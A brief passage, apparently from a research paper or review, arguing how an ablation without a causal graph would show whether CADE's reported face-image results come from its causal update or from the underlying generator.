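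If CADE's central claim is right, the causal update should raise either the success rate at the same level of realism or the realism at the same success rate. If the version without a graph does just as well on both, the face results are due to the generator.
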